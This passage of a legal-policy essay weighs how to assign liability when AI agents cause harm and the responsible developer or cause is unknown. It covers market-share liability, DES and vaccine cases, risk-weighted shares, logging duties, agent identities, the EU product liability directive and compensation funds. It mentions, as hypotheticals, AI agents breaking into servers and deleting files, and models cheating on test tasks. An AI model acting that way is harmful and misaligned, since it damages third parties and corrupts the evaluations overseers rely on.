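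Measuring market share by users would count millions of people who ask a chatbot for recipes and never run an agent. Revenue would overstate the share of expensive models and put free ones at zero. Tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, are closer to actual use, but a model that reasons at length uses more of them to do the same job. The best measure would probably be agent actions, such as commands run or files changed, since these are what can harm someone else's server. The developers would all have to count actions the same way, but each would benefit from a definition that made its own share smaller.

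Market share is even harder to measure for downloaded models, because one download may run on thousands of machines or on none, and people can copy and modify the model without telling its developer. A court could ask cloud companies what their customers run, or commission a survey, but neither would cover models run on a hacker's own computer. Companies sold DES for use in pregnancy for 24 years, whereas an AI developer may gain or lose a large part of the market in months, so the clinic would also need figures from around the time of the attack.

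### The clinic's claim in numbers

Suppose the court solves these problems and finds that A has 60% of agent use, B 30% and C 10%. Suppose also that B's model is twice as likely as A's to cause this kind of harm each time someone uses it, and C's is eight times as likely. To weight the shares by risk, the court multiplies each developer's share by its relative risk, which gives 60, 60 and 80. These add up to 200, so A and B are each responsible for 30% of the total risk and C for 40%.

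| How the court divides $100,000 | A pays | B pays | C pays | Clinic recovers if C is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| By use and risk | $30,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The risk-weighted division is fairer to A but can be worse for the clinic. The most dangerous model may well come from a small or foreign developer that the clinic can't make pay, and under several liability nobody else covers its share. The choice of method may also decide whether the clinic has a case. A and B account for 90% of use, which is surely a substantial share, but only 60% of the risk. The Sindell court set no minimum share, though a student article that influenced it had suggested 75 to 80% of the market.

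Rostron's proposal, which he calls proportional share liability, is based on risk weighting. He would drop the requirement of fungibility and let courts use any information that helps them divide the loss reasonably. For vaccines, they could adjust market shares using the results of product tests. For brake pads, they could rely on experts' estimates of relative risk. For guns, they could ignore market shares and divide liability for untraceable injuries among manufacturers in proportion to the injuries that investigators had traced to each.

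The gun method would work badly for AI now. OpenAI's own disclosures did much to link its agents to the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare incidents. If courts divided losses based on those three incidents, OpenAI would pay for every untraceable attack, and other developers would learn not to disclose their own incidents.

Test results are more promising, but a court would have to use them cautiously. Suppose one model has 99% of use and cheats on 1% of its test tasks, while another has 1% of use and cheats on 60%. If the court treated cheating rates as a measure of risk and weighted each model's share of use accordingly, the second developer would pay 38% of the loss. That share is far too large to base on a test that doesn't measure the harm in question.

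Rostron's best argument is that courts should look for reasonable estimates instead of demanding perfect ones. If experts could say only that C's model is between four and sixteen times as risky as A's, C's share of the clinic's loss would be between $25,000 and $57,000. That range is wide, but all of it is above the $10,000 C would owe if the loss were divided by use alone.

### Why one case is not enough

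In any single case, market-share liability gets the amounts wrong. A pays $60,000 whether or not its model wiped the server, but it should pay $100,000 if the model did and nothing if it didn't. The Sindell court defended the approach by arguing that these errors even out over many cases.

Each developer's payments will come to match the harm its model did only if the shares reflect the real risks. Suppose developer A's model is responsible for 60% of untraceable attacks, each costing $100,000, and A pays 60% of each loss. After ten independent attacks, A will have paid $600,000, but the harm its model did will typically differ from that by about $155,000 through chance alone. After 1,000 attacks, A will have paid $60 million, and the typical gap will be about $1.55 million, or less than 3%. But if one untraceable attack costs $500 million, there may never be enough similar cases to balance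 it.

More cases don't correct a bias in the shares. Suppose there are 100 attacks on clinics, and A's model carries out 30 of them, B's 30 and C's 40, as the risk weights predict. If courts divide the losses by use, A pays $6 million for $3 million of harm, while C pays $1 million for $4 million of harm. After 1,000 attacks, A's overpayment and C's underpayment would each be ten times as large.

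Lior's hope that liability would encourage record-keeping depends on this bias and on whether courts allow exculpation. If they do, A can use complete logs to prove that its model was not involved in 70 of the attacks, and pay only the $3 million it should. C has the opposite incentive, because good records would raise its bill from $1 million to $4 million. Under New York's rule, A would have no such reason to keep logs, because it would owe its share of untraceable losses even after proving its innocence. The Californian rule is therefore better for AI.

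Exculpation can reduce what victims recover. If A clears itself and the court leaves the other shares unchanged, the clinic recovers only $40,000. Washington's version can make up the difference by raising the shares of companies that can't prove how much they sold, which would often be the developers of downloadable models.

A court could also define the market more narrowly, as the Sindell court did when it counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages. If developers that host their own models keep good logs and disclose what they find, most untraceable attacks will come from downloaded models. The market would then be the models that could have carried out the attack without leaving a record with their developer.

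## Fairness, innovation and less sweeping remedies

Common-enterprise liability and market-share liability both make firms pay without the usual proof against each of them. The argument for doing so has four premises, and anyone who rejects one of them has a reason to reject the rules:

1. A victim who did nothing wrong should not have to bear the loss.
2. It is fair to charge a firm that created a risk of this kind of harm, even if nobody can show that its own risk led to the harm.
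3. Charging such firms makes products safer without driving useful ones off the market.
4. No narrower remedy would do the job.

### Innocent victims and innocent firms

The Sindell court's main reason for its rule was that, between an innocent claimant and negligent companies, the companies should bear the cost. This reasoning applies only to companies that were negligent. If B's model wiped the clinic's server, and A and C had taken every reasonable precaution, A and C are as innocent as the clinic. The clinic's innocence is then no reason to make them pay rather than anybody else.

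A California appeal court relied on this distinction in *Sheffield v. Eli Lilly*, a polio vaccine case summarised in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989). One manufacturer had allegedly failed to inactivate the virus in its vaccine, and the court thought it unfair to hold four innocent manufacturers liable for a fifth's mistake. In *Morris v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1987), however, a federal court in California allowed market-share liability against the makers of another vaccine, to the extent that they had all used the same substandard methods.

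Vladeck's builders need not have been careless, so he can't use the Sindell court's argument. But he has an advantage that Sindell lacked, because it is certain that the car hit Mrs Arnold and that its builders made it. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that tort law ordinarily requires both wrongdoing and causation. The Sindell court relaxed causation but kept wrongdoing, while Vladeck gives up wrongdoing and requires a causal link only to the car as a whole, not to each part. A rule that charged careful AI developers by market share would give up both requirements and would resemble a tax more than tort law.

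### Harm and the risk of harm

Corrective justice is the idea that someone who wrongs another person must repair the harm to that person. Ernest Weinrib, one of its leading theorists, holds that tort liability inherently requires proof of causation in the individual case, according to *The Challenge to the Individual Causation Requirement in Mass Products Torts*. Huberman takes a similar view, drawing on Weinrib, Arthur Ripstein and Benjamin Zipursky. On this account, people owe each other a duty not to injure, and a careless act that injures nobody leaves nothing to repair. The opposing view is that a firm owes something for the risks it imposes, regardless of who gets hurt.

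The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tested these views in 1984 by changing the case of the two hunters, Tice and Simonson. In her version, evidence turns up during the trial that makes it practically certain the pellet came from Tice's gun. The men were equally careless, and it was only luck that Tice's pellet hit and not Simonson's, but Thomson thinks Tice alone should pay.

In *Causation and Liability*, Fischer and Ennis divide her argument into two steps. First, suppose a man deliberately injures himself. He can't make his neighbour pay for the injury, even if the neighbour was throwing bricks at him at the time, because the neighbour is protected by his own freedom of action. Second, suppose we know only that the neighbour didn't cause the injury. Everything true of the neighbour is then consistent with the man having injured himself, so nothing about the neighbour makes him liable.

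Fischer and Ennis doubt the first step of Thomson's argument and reject the second. They argue that the man who injures himself has no claim on his neighbour because he has no claim on anyone. If a third person injured him, he does have a claim, and it may be fair for the brick-thrower to pay part of it. Freedom of action doesn't help Thomson either, they say, because it could mean freedom to do anything that doesn't injure others or freedom to do anything that doesn't put them at serious risk, and she needs a reason to prefer the first. They defend a view they call Kantian, that two people who behave equally badly towards a victim should be equally liable because the difference between them is luck that neither controls.

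They don't claim to have proved this, and they think it unworkable in practice, because carelessness often leaves no trace and a court could rarely find everyone who had been equally careless. They also wouldn't hold liable a hunter who stayed at home with a cold, even if he would have been just as careless in the field.

California's version of market-share liability allows exculpation, which would free Simonson in Thomson's version, so someone who agrees with Thomson can still accept the Californian rule. New York does not allow exculpation, and defending its rule requires something like the Kantian view.

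Weinrib's objection is harder to answer, because even in California a company may pay someone it never harmed. The best reply is that a company with a tenth of DES sales almost certainly harmed some of the daughters. Over many cases it pays roughly what it owes, though partly to the wrong people. That seems a small injustice compared with leaving all the daughters without compensation.

The answer is weaker for AI when there have been few attacks. If there is a 10% chance that C's model was behind any given untraceable attack, there is about a 35% chance that it was behind none of the first ten, so C could pay ten victims without having harmed anyone. After 100 attacks, the chance that C's model was behind none of them is less than one in 30,000.

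### Careful firms and careless rivals

Sharing losses weakens competitors' incentives much as it weakens those of the connector's supplier. Suppose untraceable attacks cause $30 million of losses a year, and A, B and C each have a third of the market and cause a third of the losses. A could spend $4 million on safeguards that halve the harm its model does, from $10 million to $5 million. If courts divided losses by use, A's bill would drop by only $1.7 million, because its rivals would share the saving. If courts could weight the shares accurately by risk, A would save the full $5 million.

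Without any such rule, however, A would pay nothing for untraceable attacks, so fear of liability for them wouldn't persuade it to spend even $1 million. The diluted incentive the rule creates is better than none, at least for firms that stay in the market.

Some developers may leave the market. Under several liability, a newcomer with 1% of the market owes 1% of each loss, which it can plan for. Under industry-wide liability, it could owe the whole loss. Developers that publish models for download would have trouble with either rule, because they may earn nothing from most copies, can't switch a copy off, and have no records that could clear them. They also aren't paid for much of the good their models do. Hugging Face, for example, used a downloaded model to investigate its own break-in. Making these developers pay for the harm could therefore drive out models that do more good than harm.

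Vladeck's reply, that predictable liability helps innovation, is plausible for a car manufacturer that knows its accident record and can insure against accidents. It is less plausible for market-share liability, where a developer's bill depends on what its rivals' models do and how many people use them.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a blunter reply from a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a fair answer to the company that made the charger, but not to a competitor that makes safe chargers and still has to pay part of the damages.

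### The whooping cough vaccine

New Jersey's courts weighed some of these arguments in *Shackil*. In 1972, when Deanna Marrero was almost two, she had a booster against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. She developed severe brain damage. Her mother learned of a possible link to the vaccine only in 1984. By then nobody could find out who had made it, because the doctor had kept no record of the brand and his pharmacist had died.

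The trial court dismissed the claims against the manufacturers. An intermediate appeal court revived them, and its lead opinion favoured dividing liability according to market share, adjusted for risk. In 1989 the Supreme Court of New Jersey overturned that decision and refused to apply market-share liability.

The court refused to apply market-share liability mainly because it feared for the supply of vaccines and for research into safer ones. Whooping cough had killed as many as 7,518 people in a single epidemic. The number of companies making the vaccine had fallen from five in 1984 to two, and the price had risen from 11 cents a dose in 1984 to $11.40 in 1986, including $8 for insurance. Differences between the vaccines mattered less. One manufacturer's version was safer, but the court did not rule out a market-share analysis for the other five, partly because a study of four brands had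 found no significant difference in serious reactions.

These figures are weak evidence against market-share liability. They are a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the court took its explanation of why companies had left from a vice-president of Wyeth, one of the manufacturers. Even excluding the cost of insurance, the price had risen about thirtyfold. The rise also came before courts had begun to apply market-share liability to vaccines, so it can show only what ordinary liability may do to a small industry.

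The insurance may not have been overpriced. Congressional staff put the rate of this kind of severe injury at one in 110,000 doses. At $8 a dose, that comes to $880,000 per injury, which is not excessive for a child who needs constant care for life.

The court confined its ruling to vaccines and said the case might turn out to be an exception. It also relied on a federal scheme that already compensated injured children. Justice O'Hern, dissenting, thought the majority's real reason was its belief that vaccines are worth their risks, which the claimants had never had a proper chance to contest. The clinic could argue that neither of the majority's stated reasons applies to AI, because nobody expects the supply of AI models to run out and the clinic has no comparable compensation scheme.

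### Records and identities

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that courts can often get around the opacity of AI by asking whether a firm behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective, since neither question depends on how the system reached its decision. If they are right, the clinic could sometimes win without finding the faulty part, but it would still need to know which firm to sue.

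The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would require producers to build in logging where the records are typically essential for establishing what happened and the costs are proportionate. If a firm had no logs or refused to hand them over, a court would presume whatever the missing records were needed to prove, unless the firm proved otherwise.

In the group's example, two driverless cars exchange signals about which should go first, and then collide. One owner refuses to disclose her car's data, so the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first but then went first itself. The group would not require logs in a talking doll, because recording children's conversations would do more harm than good.

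When nobody knows which part caused the harm, this presumption is usually fairer than joint liability. If the developer and the deployer can show what their software did, but the connector's supplier kept no records, the court presumes that the connector caused the deletion, and the other two firms pay nothing. But if all three have complete logs and still nobody can explain the deletion, the presumption doesn't apply because no records are missing. Vladeck's rule would still be useful then.

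Courts could also use logs to identify an unknown maker. If A and B search their records and find no trace of the attack, and C kept no records, a court might presume that C's model was responsible. That would go far beyond the group's proposal, because C would be presumed responsible for every unexplained attack. Publishers of downloadable models would fare worst, because they cannot log how their models are used. If a court excused them for that reason, the clinic would still not know whom to sue.

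If the cause is unknown, a log showing an agent deleting the clinic's files at the minute they vanished would rule out the failing disk. Logs are less useful for identifying an anonymous operator, because they may contain only the false name on the account.

Srinivasan proposes giving every agent a verifiable identity, which would work like a number plate. An agent might present a digital signature identifying its developer and the account behind it, and a server could reject agents without one. In the RubyGems attack, a signature could have provided proof in place of the "oai" label. Signatures could reveal an unknown maker and, if someone had checked who opened the account, an anonymous operator. Signatures at each handoff between agents would show which agents took part, but not which one made the mistake.

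However, an operator who sends an agent to break into a server won't have it identify itself, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove the signing software. Identities would help most when an agent causes harm while doing a legitimate task.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe is about to try some narrower remedies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including AI and other software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier.

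Under one of its rules, a victim who can't identify a manufacturer, importer or other responsible firm in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month can be liable itself. This rule is easier to defend than market-share liability, because the distributor handled the product that did the harm and can protect itself by keeping its invoices. It could help someone injured by an AI product from a reseller that won't say who made it, but not the victim of an unidentified agent that broke in from outside, because that victim has no distributor to ask.

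The directive also makes an unknown part less of an obstacle. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. These presumptions cover only the defect and its link to the damage, so they don't help a victim show whose product it was.

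The clinic can't use any of these rules if it is a company, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because her allergy record had vanished might have a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some downloadable models.

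Member states have to write the directive into national law, and Austria is late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such legislation, and Stanciuc reports that EU lawmakers are split on it.

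### Compensation funds

If no liable firm can be found, or the liable firm is insolvent, the directive allows member states to pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. EU countries already have such schemes for people injured by hit-and-run or uninsured drivers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought that AI would mostly not need new funds if the liability rules worked. But where the law requires insurance, it recommended a fund for harm by unidentified or uninsured technology. It also suggested that people seriously injured by hackers could claim compensation from the state, as victims of violent crime can.

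A fund like those that compensate hit-and-run victims covers cases where the maker is unknown, the operator is anonymous, or both, as long as the victim can show that an AI agent did the damage. If the fund pays regardless of fault, it also covers cases where no one can tell which part of the system was responsible.

Cases where the cause of the harm is unknown are harder. The American vaccine scheme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official list and the symptoms began within a set time. Lost files look the same whether an AI agent deleted them or a disk failed, so a similar presumption for AI would attract claims for ordinary disk failures. EU law lets countries exclude property damage by unidentified vehicles from their motor funds, presumably because anyone with a dented car could blame a driver nobody saw.

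The Supreme Court of New Jersey said the vaccine scheme, with its tax on each dose, could count as a form of collective liability. O'Hern thought New York's version of market-share liability was the closest to it. A similar fund for AI would be market-share liability collected in advance. A flat levy on agent use would cost careful and careless developers the same, so it would do little to improve safety. But no court would have to treat a developer as responsible for a particular attack, and the cost would be as predictable as Vladeck wanted. The fund could also take over victims' claims and sue the developer if it were later identified.

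Victims usually give something up in return. For vaccinations before October 1988, the American scheme paid for care but capped compensation for pain and suffering, lost earnings and legal fees at $30,000 in total. Deanna Marrero's family could have dropped their lawsuit and applied to the scheme, but they stayed in court. When the manufacturers won, the family also lost the right to claim from the scheme.
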